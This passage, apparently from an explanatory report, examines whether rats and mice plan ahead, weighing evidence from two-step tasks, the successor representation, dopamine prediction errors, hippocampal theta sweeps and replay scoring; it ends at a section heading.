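One remedy is to change where the actions lead. If action A sometimes becomes the usual way to reach state b, the rule "reward in b, so choose B" stops working. A planner can adjust by updating its transition function. A hidden-state learner would have to track combinations of where the rewards are and which actions lead to each state.

Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021), in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, built this into a task for 17 mice. Each mouse chose between a top and a bottom port, and its choice usually opened a port on one side and occasionally the one on the other. The payoffs and the transitions each reversed between some blocks, which lasted about 64 trials. By the end of a block in which one choice was better, the mice chose it 68% of the time. They adjusted somewhat faster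 when the transitions reversed than when the payoffs did.

The new design changes how planning shows up in behavior. A planner that is still learning the transitions takes a common transition as confirmation that its action leads where it wanted to go, so it tends to repeat the action. The mice repeated choices after common transitions, which a purely model-free learner hardly does. They also repeated rewarded choices. But the classic sign of planning, a reversal of this reward effect after rare transitions, was missing when the analysis considered only the previous trial and appeared only for trials further back.

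Akam and colleagues concluded that the mice mixed both methods. Their best-fitting model also had to assume that the mice forgot the values of options they had not tried and tended to repeat themselves in several ways. The case for planning therefore depends more on fitted models than the simple four-row table suggests. But the same study found that mice behaved very differently when the transitions stayed fixed, which adds to the suspicion that fixed transitions encourage some other strategy.

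Researchers imaged 2,385 neurons in four mice, in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The neurons' activity represented which state an action would lead to and whether that prediction turned out to be right. Disrupting the region with light interfered with the mice's use of observed transitions to guide later choices, while simple reinforcement by reward continued. This is what one would expect if the region helps to learn or use a transition function, which a learner with only stored action values would not need.

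### Reading the strategy from dopamine

Neural recordings can also help when the transitions stay fixed. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) gave 18 mice a task with fixed 80/20 transitions and upper and lower reward ports whose payoffs moved in opposite directions. Over 181,323 trials, the mice repeated a choice after a reward that followed a common transition and tended to switch after a reward that followed a rare one. When they got no reward, the kind of transition made little difference to their next choice.

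Neither a standard planner nor a standard hidden-state learner shows this imbalance between reward and its absence. The researchers modified each to learn more from rewards, and both then matched the mice well. The researchers could not tell from behaviour alone which strategy the mice used, either by formally comparing the two models or by using a model that blended them. The 2015 simulations had distinguished the two strategies, but they used 100,000 trials per learner, about ten times as many as the average mouse completed, and real mice do not follow either strategy exactly.

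The two strategies differ in how a reward at one port affects the value of the other. A standard planner stores a separate value for each port, so a reward at the upper port does not change the value of the lower port. A hidden-state learner takes that reward as evidence that the lower port is now poor. The researchers looked for this difference in the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger, and in the activity of the neurons that release it. Many neuroscientists interpret bursts of this activity as prediction errors. When a mouse had just found a reward at one port and the next trial sent it to the other, its dopamine response to learning where it was being sent was lower, as hidden-state inference predicts.

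The researchers then activated or inhibited the dopamine neurons when the outcome occurred. Neither manipulation affected later choices, although real rewards affected them strongly. The researchers concluded that these highly trained mice use a reward as information about the state of the world to guide their next choice, rather than relying on the dopamine response it triggers.

This is good evidence that the mice knew how the two ports were connected, but weaker evidence that they did not look ahead. A planner can know about the connection too. The model that Miller and colleagues fitted to their rats lowers the value of one outcome port when the other gives a reward, then uses the transition function to choose. Such a model would predict the same dip in dopamine. The experiment does not show whether a mouse that believes the lower port is good chooses by a memorised rule or by working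 out which action leads there.

### Storing a forecast instead of searching

Even a correct response to changed rewards, with no memorised rule for each case, need not involve simulation. The successor representation, which came up earlier as a stored forecast of later states, is the clearest example. For each starting state s, it holds a number for every state s′:

> M(s, s′) = E[ 1(s₀ = s′) + γ 1(s₁ = s′) + γ² 1(s₂ = s′) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

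Here s₁ is the state one step later, s₂ the state after that, and so on. The term 1(s₁ = s′) equals 1 if the animal is in s′ at that step and 0 if it isn't, and E means the average over the possible futures. M(s, s′) is therefore the expected number of visits to s′, with later visits counted for less. If R(s′) is the reward found in s′, the value of a state is a single sum:

> V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

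The learner can acquire the forecast by trial and error. On moving from s to the next state s₁, it makes the same kind of correction as Q-learning does, with a visit in place of a reward:

> M(s, s′) ← M(s, s′) + α [ 1(s = s′) + γ M(s₁, s′) − M(s, s′) ]

To compare actions, it keeps a separate forecast for each action in a state.

An animal at a maze junction can turn left, through the left arm to box P, or right, through the right arm to box Q. Each box is two steps from the junction, so with γ = 0.9 the forecast is 0.81 for P after a left turn and 0.81 for Q after a right turn. P holds 4 pellets and Q is empty, so turning left is worth 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 and turning right is worth 0.

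An experimenter can now make one of two changes. One is to move the food to Q, then place the rat in each box so that it discovers the move. The other is to leave the food in P but swap the passages, so that the left arm leads to Q and the right arm to P. The rat learns about the swap by starting in each arm and walking to the box, without passing the junction.

| Next turn at the junction | Food moved to Q | Passages swapped |
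|---|---|---|
| Model-free learner | left (wrong) | left (wrong) |
| Successor representation | right | left (wrong) |
| Model-based learner | right | right |

After the food moves, the learner with the forecast only has to replace the reward in its sum, so it immediately values the right turn at 0.81 × 4 = 3.24. After the swap, it updates its forecasts for the two arms but not for the junction, because the update affects only the state the animal has just left. So it turns left and finds an empty box. A model-based learner uses the new links as soon as it has learned them.

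By this standard, the two-step task cannot separate a forecast from a plan, even if the transitions reverse. Only one transition lies between the first choice and the state where reward is delivered, so the forecast for option A contains the same probabilities as the transition function, apart from the discount. When the transitions reverse, both learners discover it the same way, by choosing A and seeing where it leads. A test that separates them needs at least one more transition, and the animal has to learn about the change somewhere other than the choice point.

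*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* points out that the devaluation results from rats with damage to the striatum fit a brain that never searches through possible futures. On this account, the dorsomedial striatum computes values from a stored forecast, and the dorsolateral striatum stores values directly. A rat with dorsomedial damage would have to rely on the stored values and so ignore devaluation, while a rat with dorsolateral damage could still use the forecast and respond to it.

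Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman proposed in *The hippocampus as a predictive map* (2017) that the hippocampus may also hold such a forecast. On their account, a place cell's firing reflects how strongly the animal's current position predicts a visit to the cell's preferred place, so the cell should also fire in places that usually lead there. If they are right, silencing the hippocampus could lower a rat's planning score on the two-step task by removing a stored forecast rather than interrupting a simulation.

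## Does the brain's reward signal learn only from rewards received?

The midbrain neurons that release dopamine provide better evidence for trial-and-error learning than choices on the two-step task do. A brain that learns as Q-learning does should contain a signal that behaves like the prediction error, and neuroscientists found such a signal in these neurons in the 1990s.

### A signal that fits the equation

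*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys with a learning rule that engineers already used. In one task, a small light came on, the monkey reached for a lever, and a drop of juice followed. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its resting rate when the juice was due, even though this was more than a second after the light and nothing in between marked the time.

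The learning rule is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology in the early 1980s. Its prediction error at time t is:

> δ(t) = r(t) + γ V(t + 1) − V(t)

This is the bracketed term from the Q-learning update, with the value of the animal's situation, V, in place of the values of its actions. Suppose the juice is worth 1, discounting is negligible and the monkey can't predict when the light will come on.

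| | Error at the light | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After training, juice arrives | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After training, no juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The neurons matched this pattern, with a burst for an error of 1, no change for 0 and a dip for −1. The rule also explains a behavioural result called blocking. After a rat learns that a light predicts food, the experimenter adds a sound to the light. The rat learns nothing about the sound, even though food always follows it, because the light already predicts the food and the error is zero.

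Researchers came to treat dopamine as the brain's model-free teaching signal. Computing the reward prediction error requires only the current reward and two successive value estimates, so a rat can learn which of many turns led to a dead end without remembering its whole route. Dopamine neurons also responded alike to apple and to juice, so their output seemed to be a single number for how much better or worse things were than expected. Such a number can adjust a stored value, but it can't specify which place follows which turn.

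The match was more impressive because Sutton and Barto had based their rule on behaviour, not on recordings of dopamine neurons. David Badre of Brown University, quoted by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, attributes the work's influence to the link it drew between the brain and artificial learning systems. Later experiments added causal evidence. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, note that very brief artificial changes in the firing of dopamine neurons can substitute for natural errors and drive learning.

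But V in the formula could be either a stored number, as in the model-free account, or the output of an internal model. The monkeys had experienced the light and the juice together many times, so both methods would have given the same V.

### A sound that never came with food

Sadacca and colleagues separated the two kinds of value with sensory preconditioning, a procedure in which an animal learns that one neutral event leads to another before either is linked to reward. They trained 14 rats with four sounds: a clicker, a tone, a noise and a siren.

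1. Preconditioning. The clicker comes just before the tone, and the noise just before the siren. The rats get no food.
2. Conditioning. The tone now brings food and the siren does not. The rats do not hear the clicker or the noise.
3. Test. The rats hear the clicker and the noise again, without food.

In the test, the rats spent more time at the food cup during the clicker than during the noise. The 52 probable dopamine neurons the researchers recorded also fired more to the clicker. The neurons that responded most strongly to the tone compared with the siren also tended to respond most strongly to the clicker compared with the noise.

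Temporal-difference learning from experienced events cannot give the clicker any value. During preconditioning there was no reward and the tone had no value yet, so the prediction error was zero. By the time the tone had gained value, the rats were no longer hearing the clicker before it. The neurons also responded to the noise, perhaps because the rats had not heard it for days, but they had not heard the clicker for days either.

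However, the tone may have reminded the rats of the clicker during conditioning, so that they were thinking of it when the food arrived. Ordinary model-free learning could then have attached a value to the clicker, and the rats would not have needed to infer that value in the test.

Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, tested this explanation with levers that produced only sounds. Rats will work for a sound that has a stored value, even if they no longer want the food it used to predict. After the usual training, one lever played the clicker and another played the noise, and the rats pressed both rarely and about equally. They pressed more for the tone than for the siren, and still went to the food cup when they heard the clicker.

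The clicker test came first, so the rats may just have needed more practice with levers. A second experiment makes this unlikely. Other rats learned that the tone brought food before they heard the clicker paired with it, so the tone already had value when the pairing began. These rats pressed for the clicker, even though they took the lever tests in the same order.

The clicker in the original procedure therefore seems to have had no stored value. But the result is also hard to reconcile with inferred value, since a rat that infers food from the clicker should presumably want to hear it. Sharpe and colleagues suggested that the dopamine response to the clicker may signal an error unrelated to value, such as a mismatch between the sound or situation the rat expected and the one it encountered.

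### Errors about things other than reward

Further experiments by Schoenbaum's group used blocking without reward. Rats first learned that one neutral cue led to a target cue. They then received the old cue together with a new one, followed by the same target. The rats learned little about the new cue, because the target no longer surprised them. But if the experimenters used light to activate dopamine neurons as the target began, the rats did link the new cue to it. After these rats learned that the target predicted sugar pellets, they went to the food cup when the new cue appeared. They did so less if the experimenters had made the pellets unappealing.

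In a separate experiment, suppressing dopamine neurons at the transition between two neutral cues prevented rats from learning that one cue followed the other. Dopamine therefore seems to help build the part of an internal model that represents which events follow which, a part that Q-learning lacks.

*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports a stricter test. Rats respond more to a preconditioned cue after several pairings with its partner, but less after many more. If dopamine added value to the cue, stimulating dopamine release should strengthen the response even after many pairings. If dopamine strengthened the association between the cues, stimulation should make the response decline after fewer pairings, and it did.

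Dopamine also changes without artificial stimulation when rats learn about neutral events. According to *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025), dopamine in the rat striatum reflected how predictable neutral cues were before any of them had come with a reward. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors* (2024) describes dopamine responses in rats and people when a different reward of the same value arrives. These responses are hard to explain if dopamine carries only a single number for how much better or worse than expected an outcome is.

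*Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty* (Gershman, 2017) proposes a less drastic revision, in which dopamine still signals errors about reward, but those errors depend on the animal's beliefs about how cues and outcomes are related. This can explain why dopamine neurons respond to the clicker, but it less clearly explains why a rat with those beliefs would not press a lever to hear it.

### Paths the rat did not take

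These experiments involve only a step or two between cue and food. In *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment*, Krausz, Comrie and colleagues (2023) measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum, as ten rats made 16,379 runs through a maze with many turns. The maze was a triangle with a reward port at each corner and movable barriers in between. Every 50 to 70 runs, the experimenters either changed each port's chance of giving a reward or moved a barrier.

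Dopamine rose when a port gave a reward and fell when it did not, and the change was larger when the outcome was less expected. It also rose as a rat ran towards a port, and rose higher if that port had given a reward on the last visit. The researchers used the rise during the run to estimate how much reward a rat expected from each place in the maze.

Some of these expectations changed gradually. After a single reward among several failures on the same route, extra dopamine appeared near the port on the next run, then farther from it on later runs. Temporal-difference learning predicts this backward movement. Krausz and colleagues note that evidence for it had been sparse, so their result strengthens the case for model-free learning.

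Other expectations changed at once, even in places the rat had not just visited. A rat could reach each port by two routes, one from each of the other ports. If it found a reward by one route and next approached by the other, dopamine was higher even on the stretch that the two routes did not share. The rat was also more likely to choose that port. A model-free learner that stores a value for each place changes values only along the route it took. The effect remained when the researchers accounted for earlier rewards at the same port. A model with both kinds of update matched the dopamine and the rats' choices of where to turn better than a model with either one alone.

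However, the model-based part of this model keeps a running record, for each place, of how often a visit there led to each port. It combines this record with the rewards the ports have recently given, and it does not search ahead. This is close to the successor representation, so the results are good evidence that rats use knowledge of the maze to revise distant values, but not that they simulate the other route. The revision could happen either at the port just after the reward or during the next approach.

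The climb in dopamine is also hard to explain as an error, because a rat that has learned a route should have no errors left along it. Krausz and colleagues interpret the climb as a signal of value, separate from the error. But it could still be an error if a model supplies V(t + 1) and stored learning supplies V(t). For example, if the model values the next three places on the way to the port at 0.73, 0.81 and 0.9 while the stored values are still 0, then with γ = 0.9 the errors are 0.66, 0.73 and 0.81, which climb as the rat approaches. The climb should fade as the stored values approach the model's. Earlier studies did find that it fades as a route becomes routine and can return when the task changes.

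### Reward cells that move earlier

A slower backward shift occurs in the hippocampus. For *Predictive coding of reward in the hippocampus* (2026), Yaghoubi, Kumar and colleagues imaged neurons in seven mice over weeks of training. A mouse touched a lit square on a screen, waited a few seconds, then had to choose between two squares. Touching the one it had not touched before earned it milkshake at the opposite end of the box.

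As the mice gained experience, fewer cells were active during the reward, and more were active at the screen or on the way to the reward. The researchers followed 225 reward cells across sessions. In 47 of them (21%, compared with 5% expected by chance), activity moved progressively earlier. In 28 of those 47, it moved so far that the researchers reclassified the cells as screen or approach cells.

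This pattern does not require an internal model. Yaghoubi and colleagues reproduced it with a simulated learner that moved along a line of states towards a reward. The temporal-difference error adjusted both the values and the places where the simulated cells fired most. The cells first gathered around the reward, then drifted back towards the start. They did not drift back when the discount factor γ was below 0.1, which gave future reward almost no weight. A successor representation also shifts backwards, but it tends to keep or add cells at the reward, whereas in the mice the number of cells there fell.

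The slow pace also fits trial-and-error learning. An animal that looked ahead could anticipate the reward as soon as it understood the task, but these cells took weeks to shift. McGill University, where much of the work took place, describes the finding as a more sophisticated version of the learning Pavlov studied, one that uses memory and context. The mice may be learning that way, but prediction-error learning would also move the reward signal to earlier events. To test whether the cells use a model, researchers would have to change the value of the reward, or what leads to it, and see whether the cells adjust before the mouse experiences the new sequence.

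### Is dopamine a prediction error at all?

Some researchers now reject the prediction-error account. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, in proportion to the gap. In an hour, a mouse rewarded every ten minutes would therefore learn about as much from 6 rewards as a mouse rewarded every minute would learn from 60. A prediction-error learner with a fixed learning rate would learn much more from the 60 rewards. It could match the mice if its learning rate grew with the gap, but the standard rule does not explain why it would.

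The rival explanation is ANCCR, a retrospective model in which the animal looks back from a reward to find what came before it. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, dopamine in this model signals a causal association, and memory for earlier events lasts longer when rewards are further apart.

Qian and colleagues tested the two accounts by giving animals extra rewards after they had learned that a cue predicted reward. Some of the extra rewards were unannounced, and others followed a different cue. Both kinds reduced the share of rewards that the original cue preceded, so a purely backward-looking learner should weaken the link between that cue and reward equally. But the unannounced rewards weakened it more. Prediction-error learning can explain this, because unannounced rewards make the animal expect reward even without the cue, so the cue adds less to that expectation.

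*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that animals may treat different cues as alike. If some cue still precedes every reward, a general link between cues and rewards survives and protects the original link, whereas rewards without a cue weaken both. This is plausible, but it adds an assumption to rescue the model.

Other recent work supports the prediction-error account. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) discusses a new study that separated two possible effects of dopamine, and concludes that dopamine drives learning through a prediction error and does not merely make the reward seem better. The dispute is far from settled, but neither side's argument depends on animals simulating outcomes.

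### Two systems that share values

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the model-based and model-free systems keep separate values, and that the more certain system controls each choice. The dopamine evidence suggests that the two systems interact more than this. If inferred values enter the prediction error, an internal model can train the stored values that the model-free system uses. An internal model need not always act through dopamine, however. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues found that mice could use a reward to infer the state of the task, and that altering dopamine activity did not change their later choices.

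In the T-maze from the start of the report, the rat eats 4 pellets at the right end. The right turn is then worth 3.6 in its model, but the turn's stored value is still 0. If the brain computes an error from the model's value, a learning rate of 0.5 raises the stored value to 1.8, which is more than the 0.9 for turning left. The rat can then turn right on its next run by comparing the two stored values, without looking ahead at the junction. Its choice shows that it used a model, but not whether it did so at the junction or earlier.

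## What does a rat's brain represent when the rat hesitates at a fork?

If a rat thinks ahead at a junction, its hippocampus should represent places further along while the rat is still standing there. A good time to check for this is during a difficult choice, when a rat sometimes stops and turns towards one option and then the other, perhaps several times, before setting off. Karl Muenzinger and Edward Tolman described this behaviour in the 1930s. It is called vicarious trial and error because the rat seems to try out its options without taking them.

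### When rats hesitate

*A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* describes one of Tolman's set-ups, in which a black door led to a reward and a white door to an empty room. The rats turned their heads from door to door more often as they began to learn, and less often once their performance settled. *The hippocampus and exploration* describes three phases, in which the rats at first don't hesitate, then hesitate often, and finally stop hesitating.

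This is roughly what one would expect if hesitation accompanied planning, because a rat that knows nothing about its options has no model to consult, and a well-practised rat can rely on stored values. In *Corrigendum*, a correction to their study of rats on a two-step task, Hasz and Redish (2018) report that hesitation at the first choice became rarer as a rat repeated the same choice. Hesitation at the second choice increased only after an unexpected transition. Rats also hesitate after an experimenter changes which route is rewarded. *Representational changes of latent strategies in rat medial prefrontal cortex* reports that activity in the prefrontal cortex then changes several laps before the rat's behaviour does.

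But a rat has to look at Tolman's doors to see which is black, so it may be turning its head only to see them. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, tested this by damaging the hippocampus. In a task where rats had to find a reward and remember its location, intact rats hesitated more before they had found it than afterwards. Rats with hippocampal damage did not show this difference, and they chose less accurately. In a task where rats only had to tell visual cues apart, the damage affected neither learning nor hesitation. So rats probably look back and forth for at least two reasons, only one of which involves the hippocampus.

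### Sweeps into one arm, then the other

Adam Johnson and David Redish, at the University of Minnesota, recorded from 237 cells in the hippocampus of three rats during such pauses and published the results in 2007. The cells were in CA3, a part of the hippocampus whose cells are densely connected to one another. Johnson's *On the use of cognitive maps* (2008) gives a full account.

The rats ran in two mazes. The multiple-T maze had four junctions in a row, and after the last one the rat returned to the start along the left or right side. Each day, only one side had food. After a wrong turn at the last junction, the rat had to travel more than 3 metres before it could try again. The cued-choice maze had a single junction. A low tone on the way there meant food on the left, and a high tone meant food on the right.

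While a rat ran, the decoded position followed its real position closely. When it paused at the junction, cells that normally fired in the arms ahead began to fire, and the decoded position moved out along one arm and then along the other. These sweeps lasted about 0.15 seconds on average and went ahead of the rat much more than behind it. At any moment the decoder placed nearly all of the probability in one arm, whereas it would have split the probability between the two if activity had merely spread forwards.

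During the pauses, the hippocampus showed a strong theta rhythm and no sharp-wave ripples, so the sweeps were not the replay that occurs at rest. The average sweep lasted about one theta cycle.

The sweeps changed with learning. In the multiple-T maze, they covered both arms on the first laps, then mostly the arm with food, and then became less common. In the cued-choice maze, where the correct arm could change from one lap to the next, they kept covering both arms. This is the experiment's best evidence that the sweeps are related to choosing, although it comes from only two sessions in each maze.

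Still, the sweeps were too rare to have settled every choice:

| Rat and maze | Cells recorded | Laps correct | Sweeps per lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat 1, multiple-T | 62 | 92% | 1.10 |
| Rat 2, multiple-T | 70 | 78% | 0.36 |
| Rat 2, cued-choice | 72 | 63% | 1.10 |
| Rat 3, cued-choice | 33 | 93% | 0.21 |

A rat needs at least two sweeps to compare two arms. Even if the third rat's sweeps always came in pairs, it could have compared the arms on only about one lap in ten, yet it chose correctly on 93% of laps. The researchers may have missed some sweeps because that session had the fewest recorded cells, but it seems unlikely that they missed most of them.

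### Reward signals before and after the turn

To choose by looking ahead, a rat needs to know both what lies in each arm and how good that arm is. Matthijs van der Meer and Redish looked for a signal of this value in the ventral (lower) striatum, where some neurons respond to food. At the choice point, these neurons signalled reward before the rat turned towards its goal, even though no food was present.

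In *The Road Not Taken*, Steiner and Redish (2012) recorded 712 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex of four rats on a version of the multiple-T maze. To measure hesitation objectively, they added up how much each rat's direction of movement changed as it passed through the last junction. They counted laps with totals well above the session's average as vicarious trial and error. Because many of the cells responded to food and the feeders were in fixed places, the researchers could use a position decoder to estimate how strongly the cells represented reward. The estimate rose immediately after the rat reoriented.

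The order suggests that the ventral striatum could help evaluate an option, while the orbitofrontal cortex represents what the rat expects after it has decided. This fits the finding by Miller and colleagues that the orbitofrontal cortex supplies expected value for learning rather than for choosing. But the orbitofrontal estimate during hesitation was an average over all four feeders, so it can't show which reward the rat expected. And because the hippocampal, striatal and orbitofrontal recordings come from separate experiments, they can't show that a sweep into the left arm brings up the value of the food there, as planning would require.

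### Alternation at running speed

In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (2019, final version 2020), Kay, Chung and colleagues found similar activity in rats that did not pause. The rats ran towards a fork at about 50 centimetres a second and had to choose left or right without any outside cue. As they approached, cells for the left arm fired in one theta cycle and cells for the right arm in the next, so the represented path switched about eight times a second.

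If each cycle represented a random arm, any four cycles in a row would alternate perfectly by chance one time in eight. Kay and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of the cycles 10,000 times, and the shuffled data rarely contained as much alternation as the real data (P = 0.0034). They identified 141 periods of steady alternation, of which 93 passed a stricter test within their own recording session.

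In each cycle, cells for the rat's actual position fired early and cells for the arms fired late, including cells for the arm the rat did not take. The alternation was strongest near the fork, which suggests a connection with the choice. But it was also common when the rat ran fast without turning its head, so it does not require hesitation.

The arm represented at a given moment did not reliably predict which way the rat would go. A rat comparing its options should also represent the arm it does not choose, so this is not the evidence against planning that it is sometimes taken to be. Activity that represented only the arm the rat was about to take could just as well be an intention it had already formed. But activity unrelated to the choice would not predict it either. To tell whether the rat is comparing options or the activity is unrelated to its choice, researchers need to find another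 part of the brain that uses the sweeps.

*Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* reports that theta sequences in the hippocampus represented both options, while those in the prefrontal cortex predicted the choice. Over longer timescales, activity in both regions predicted the choice while the rat was still on the central stem. So the hippocampus signals the likely choice as well as rapidly sampling the alternatives. *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats* reports a similar pattern from calcium imaging, which tracks neurons by the light they give off when active. While rats waited in a start box, their hippocampal activity represented paths to possible food wells, but when a rat went to the wrong well, the activity did not predict which one it would visit.

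### Sweeps where there is nothing to choose

A simpler explanation is that the hippocampus inherits the alternation from the medial entorhinal cortex, which provides much of its input. Theta sweeps there alternate between left and right of the animal's heading on successive cycles, even when the animal is wandering in an open box. In *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026) asked whether this rhythm alone could produce the apparent planning.

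They simulated a signal that started each theta cycle at the rat's position and then moved ahead, 20 degrees to the left on one cycle and 20 degrees to the right on the next. The maze's walls did not affect the signal. Each simulated place cell fired more the closer the signal came to its preferred place. A decoder can only return places that the rat has visited, so when the signal moved off the track, it returned the best match on the track. The result looked like a sweep up the stem and into the left arm, followed by one into the right arm, although nothing in the simulation represented a choice.

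Nakano and colleagues then analysed recordings of 287 hippocampal cells and 681 cells in and next to the medial entorhinal cortex, all from one rat in an M-shaped maze. When the rat was near the fork, its hippocampal activity alternated between representing one arm and the other, and matching entorhinal cells fired about 30 to 40 milliseconds earlier. The same alternation occurred on the way back, when the rule always required the rat to turn into the centre arm, and at corners where the track went only one way.

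The result at the corners is the hardest for the planning account to explain, because a rat has nothing to decide there, but it comes from a single rat. The evidence that this rat's sweeps ignored the track is also weak. If they did, cells for the arms should fire most just before the fork, because closer to the fork the signal would overshoot the arms. The researchers found such a peak in 21 cells, but they compared the fork with whichever position had the highest average firing, which makes a difference easier to find.

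Other sweeps don't look like plans either. *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration* describes theta sequences that reached further ahead of or further behind the rat depending on its speed and the part of the maze. According to *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, firing late in the theta cycle can represent the direction opposite to the rat's heading, or a place behind the rat on a path it did not just take, neither of which would help it much in choosing its next turn.

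A fixed left-right rhythm can't explain all the evidence, though. Andrew Wikenheiser and Redish reported in 2015 that theta sequences reached further ahead when rats were travelling to more distant goals. Nakano and colleagues themselves cite work by Comrie and colleagues, in which the places represented changed with the task's rules and rewards and included places far from the rat. The rat's direction of movement and its attention to what is in front of it don't easily account for that. The changes with learning that Johnson and Redish saw also count against a purely automatic rhythm.

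Nakano and colleagues propose distinguishing the two accounts with an F-shaped maze, in which both arms branch off to the right. A fixed rhythm would still alternate between the rat's left and right, whereas sweeps that helped the rat choose would alternate between the two arms. If the alternation between the arms disappeared and the rats also made worse choices than in a T-maze, this would suggest that rats normally use the alternation, whatever its origin.

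### Calling up a distant place for a reward

In 2023, Chongxi Lai, Albert Lee and colleagues tested whether rats can control which place their hippocampus represents. They used a brain-machine interface, a device that turns neural activity into commands. Rats first ran on a ball to move through a virtual arena, while the system learned which hippocampal activity went with which place. The researchers then disconnected the ball from the display, so that the rat's view moved towards whatever place its hippocampus represented. The rats learned to reach goals this way. In a second task, the rat stayed where it was in the arena and moved an object to a goal by representing the goal's location. The rats could keep representing a distant place for several seconds.

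Michael Coulter, Loren Frank and colleagues rewarded rats whenever their hippocampal activity represented a target place away from the animal. The rats learned to produce this activity, which often represented the target without first representing the places in between.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the hippocampus represents remote places only as a by-product of movement. But reward can strengthen a pattern of neural activity much as it strengthens a lever press, so the rats in the second experiment may have learned to produce the activity by trial and error. That explanation is less likely for the virtual arena, because the goals moved and the rats had to represent different places. However, the display gave constant feedback, which a rat could use to correct itself. Representing one place for seconds is also different from representing two arms within a quarter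 of a second.

### Interfering with the sweeps

Brandy Schmidt, Anneke Duin and Redish used a drug that acts on engineered receptors to quiet chosen neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex while rats foraged among four feeding sites with different waiting times. The rats hesitated less, and their hippocampus produced fewer and poorer theta sequences. The disruption affected the start of a sequence, which represents the rat's current position, more than the later part, which represents places ahead. The prefrontal cortex therefore seems to help start these sequences, and may have less to do with which places ahead they represent.

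In a task where rats had to alternate between two arms after a delay, disrupting the medial prefrontal cortex lowered accuracy only if it happened while the rat was choosing. Disruption reduced hesitation at every stage tested, and the rats that hesitated less also tended to do worse.

However, rats can hesitate more without choosing better. Stout, Hallock and colleagues (2022), in *The ventral midline thalamus coordinates prefrontal–hippocampal neural synchrony*, silenced the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that connects the prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus. The two regions' theta rhythms became less synchronised during hesitation, and the rats hesitated more while repeating the same wrong choice.

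Prefrontal disruption affects more than the sweeps, so it can't show what the sweeps are for. *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay* (2025) describes a more selective method, in which researchers used light to activate neurons in the septum, a region that helps pace the theta rhythm, only while rats were running. Individual place cells kept their preferred places, but the theta sequences broke down. The rats learned less well even though replay was intact, so the ordered firing within theta cycles seems to matter for learning.

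Evidence that the sweeps matter for the choice is weaker. Nakano and colleagues point to two experiments that disrupted the septum at different points in a maze. Quirk and colleagues found that performance fell when they disrupted it on the return arm but not on the central stem, where the animals were heading for the fork. If the animals had been choosing using the sweeps, disruption on the stem should have done the most harm. This doesn't rule out a role for sweeps in newer or harder choices, because animals that have practised such a task may no longer need to look ahead, as the decline of hesitation with practice suggests. Zhang and colleagues also found that stimulation on the stem had no effect on performance, while stimulation during the waiting period reduced accuracy and made sharp-wave ripples less frequent.

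## Does hippocampal replay include paths the animal has never taken?

The sweeps seen when a rat hesitates at a fork follow arms it has entered many times, so they could come from memory alone. Replay, the fast reactivation of place cells while an animal rests or pauses, allows a stricter test of simulation because it might represent a path the animal has never taken.

The first evidence suggested that replay repeats past experience. According to Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that pairs of cells that fired within 100 milliseconds of each other while a rat explored also tended to fire together in its sleep afterwards, but not beforehand. Later recordings showed that larger groups of cells also kept their firing order. To show that replay goes beyond repetition, researchers have to establish that a brief burst of firing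 represents a path the animal has never taken, which is difficult.

### Scoring a single event

Researchers looking for replay first choose which moments to examine. Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth*, recorded five rats before, during and after their first runs on two tracks. They selected moments when a rat was nearly still and its recorded neurons fired together far more than usual. They found 8,485 of these candidate events in the rest period before the runs and 4,643 during pauses on the tracks.

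Each candidate then gets a score. The simplest score compares two orders. Suppose five place cells have preferred spots in the order A, B, C, D, E along a track, and during an event they fire in the order A, C, B, D, E. The rank-order correlation is

> ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

where n is the number of cells and d is the difference between a cell's places in the two orders. A score of 0.9 looks impressive, but 5 of the 120 possible orders do at least this well by luck (4.2%), and another 5 do as well backwards. Researchers who accept replay in both directions usually allow 2.5% for each, so this event fails. With five cells, only a perfect sequence passes, which is one reason these experiments need dozens of cells.

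Other scores use the decoded positions. One measures how steadily the position changes over the event, and another is based on the constant-speed path that best fits the event. Researchers usually accept an event if it scores higher on these measures than 95% of the shuffled versions of the data.

### How the shuffle changes the count

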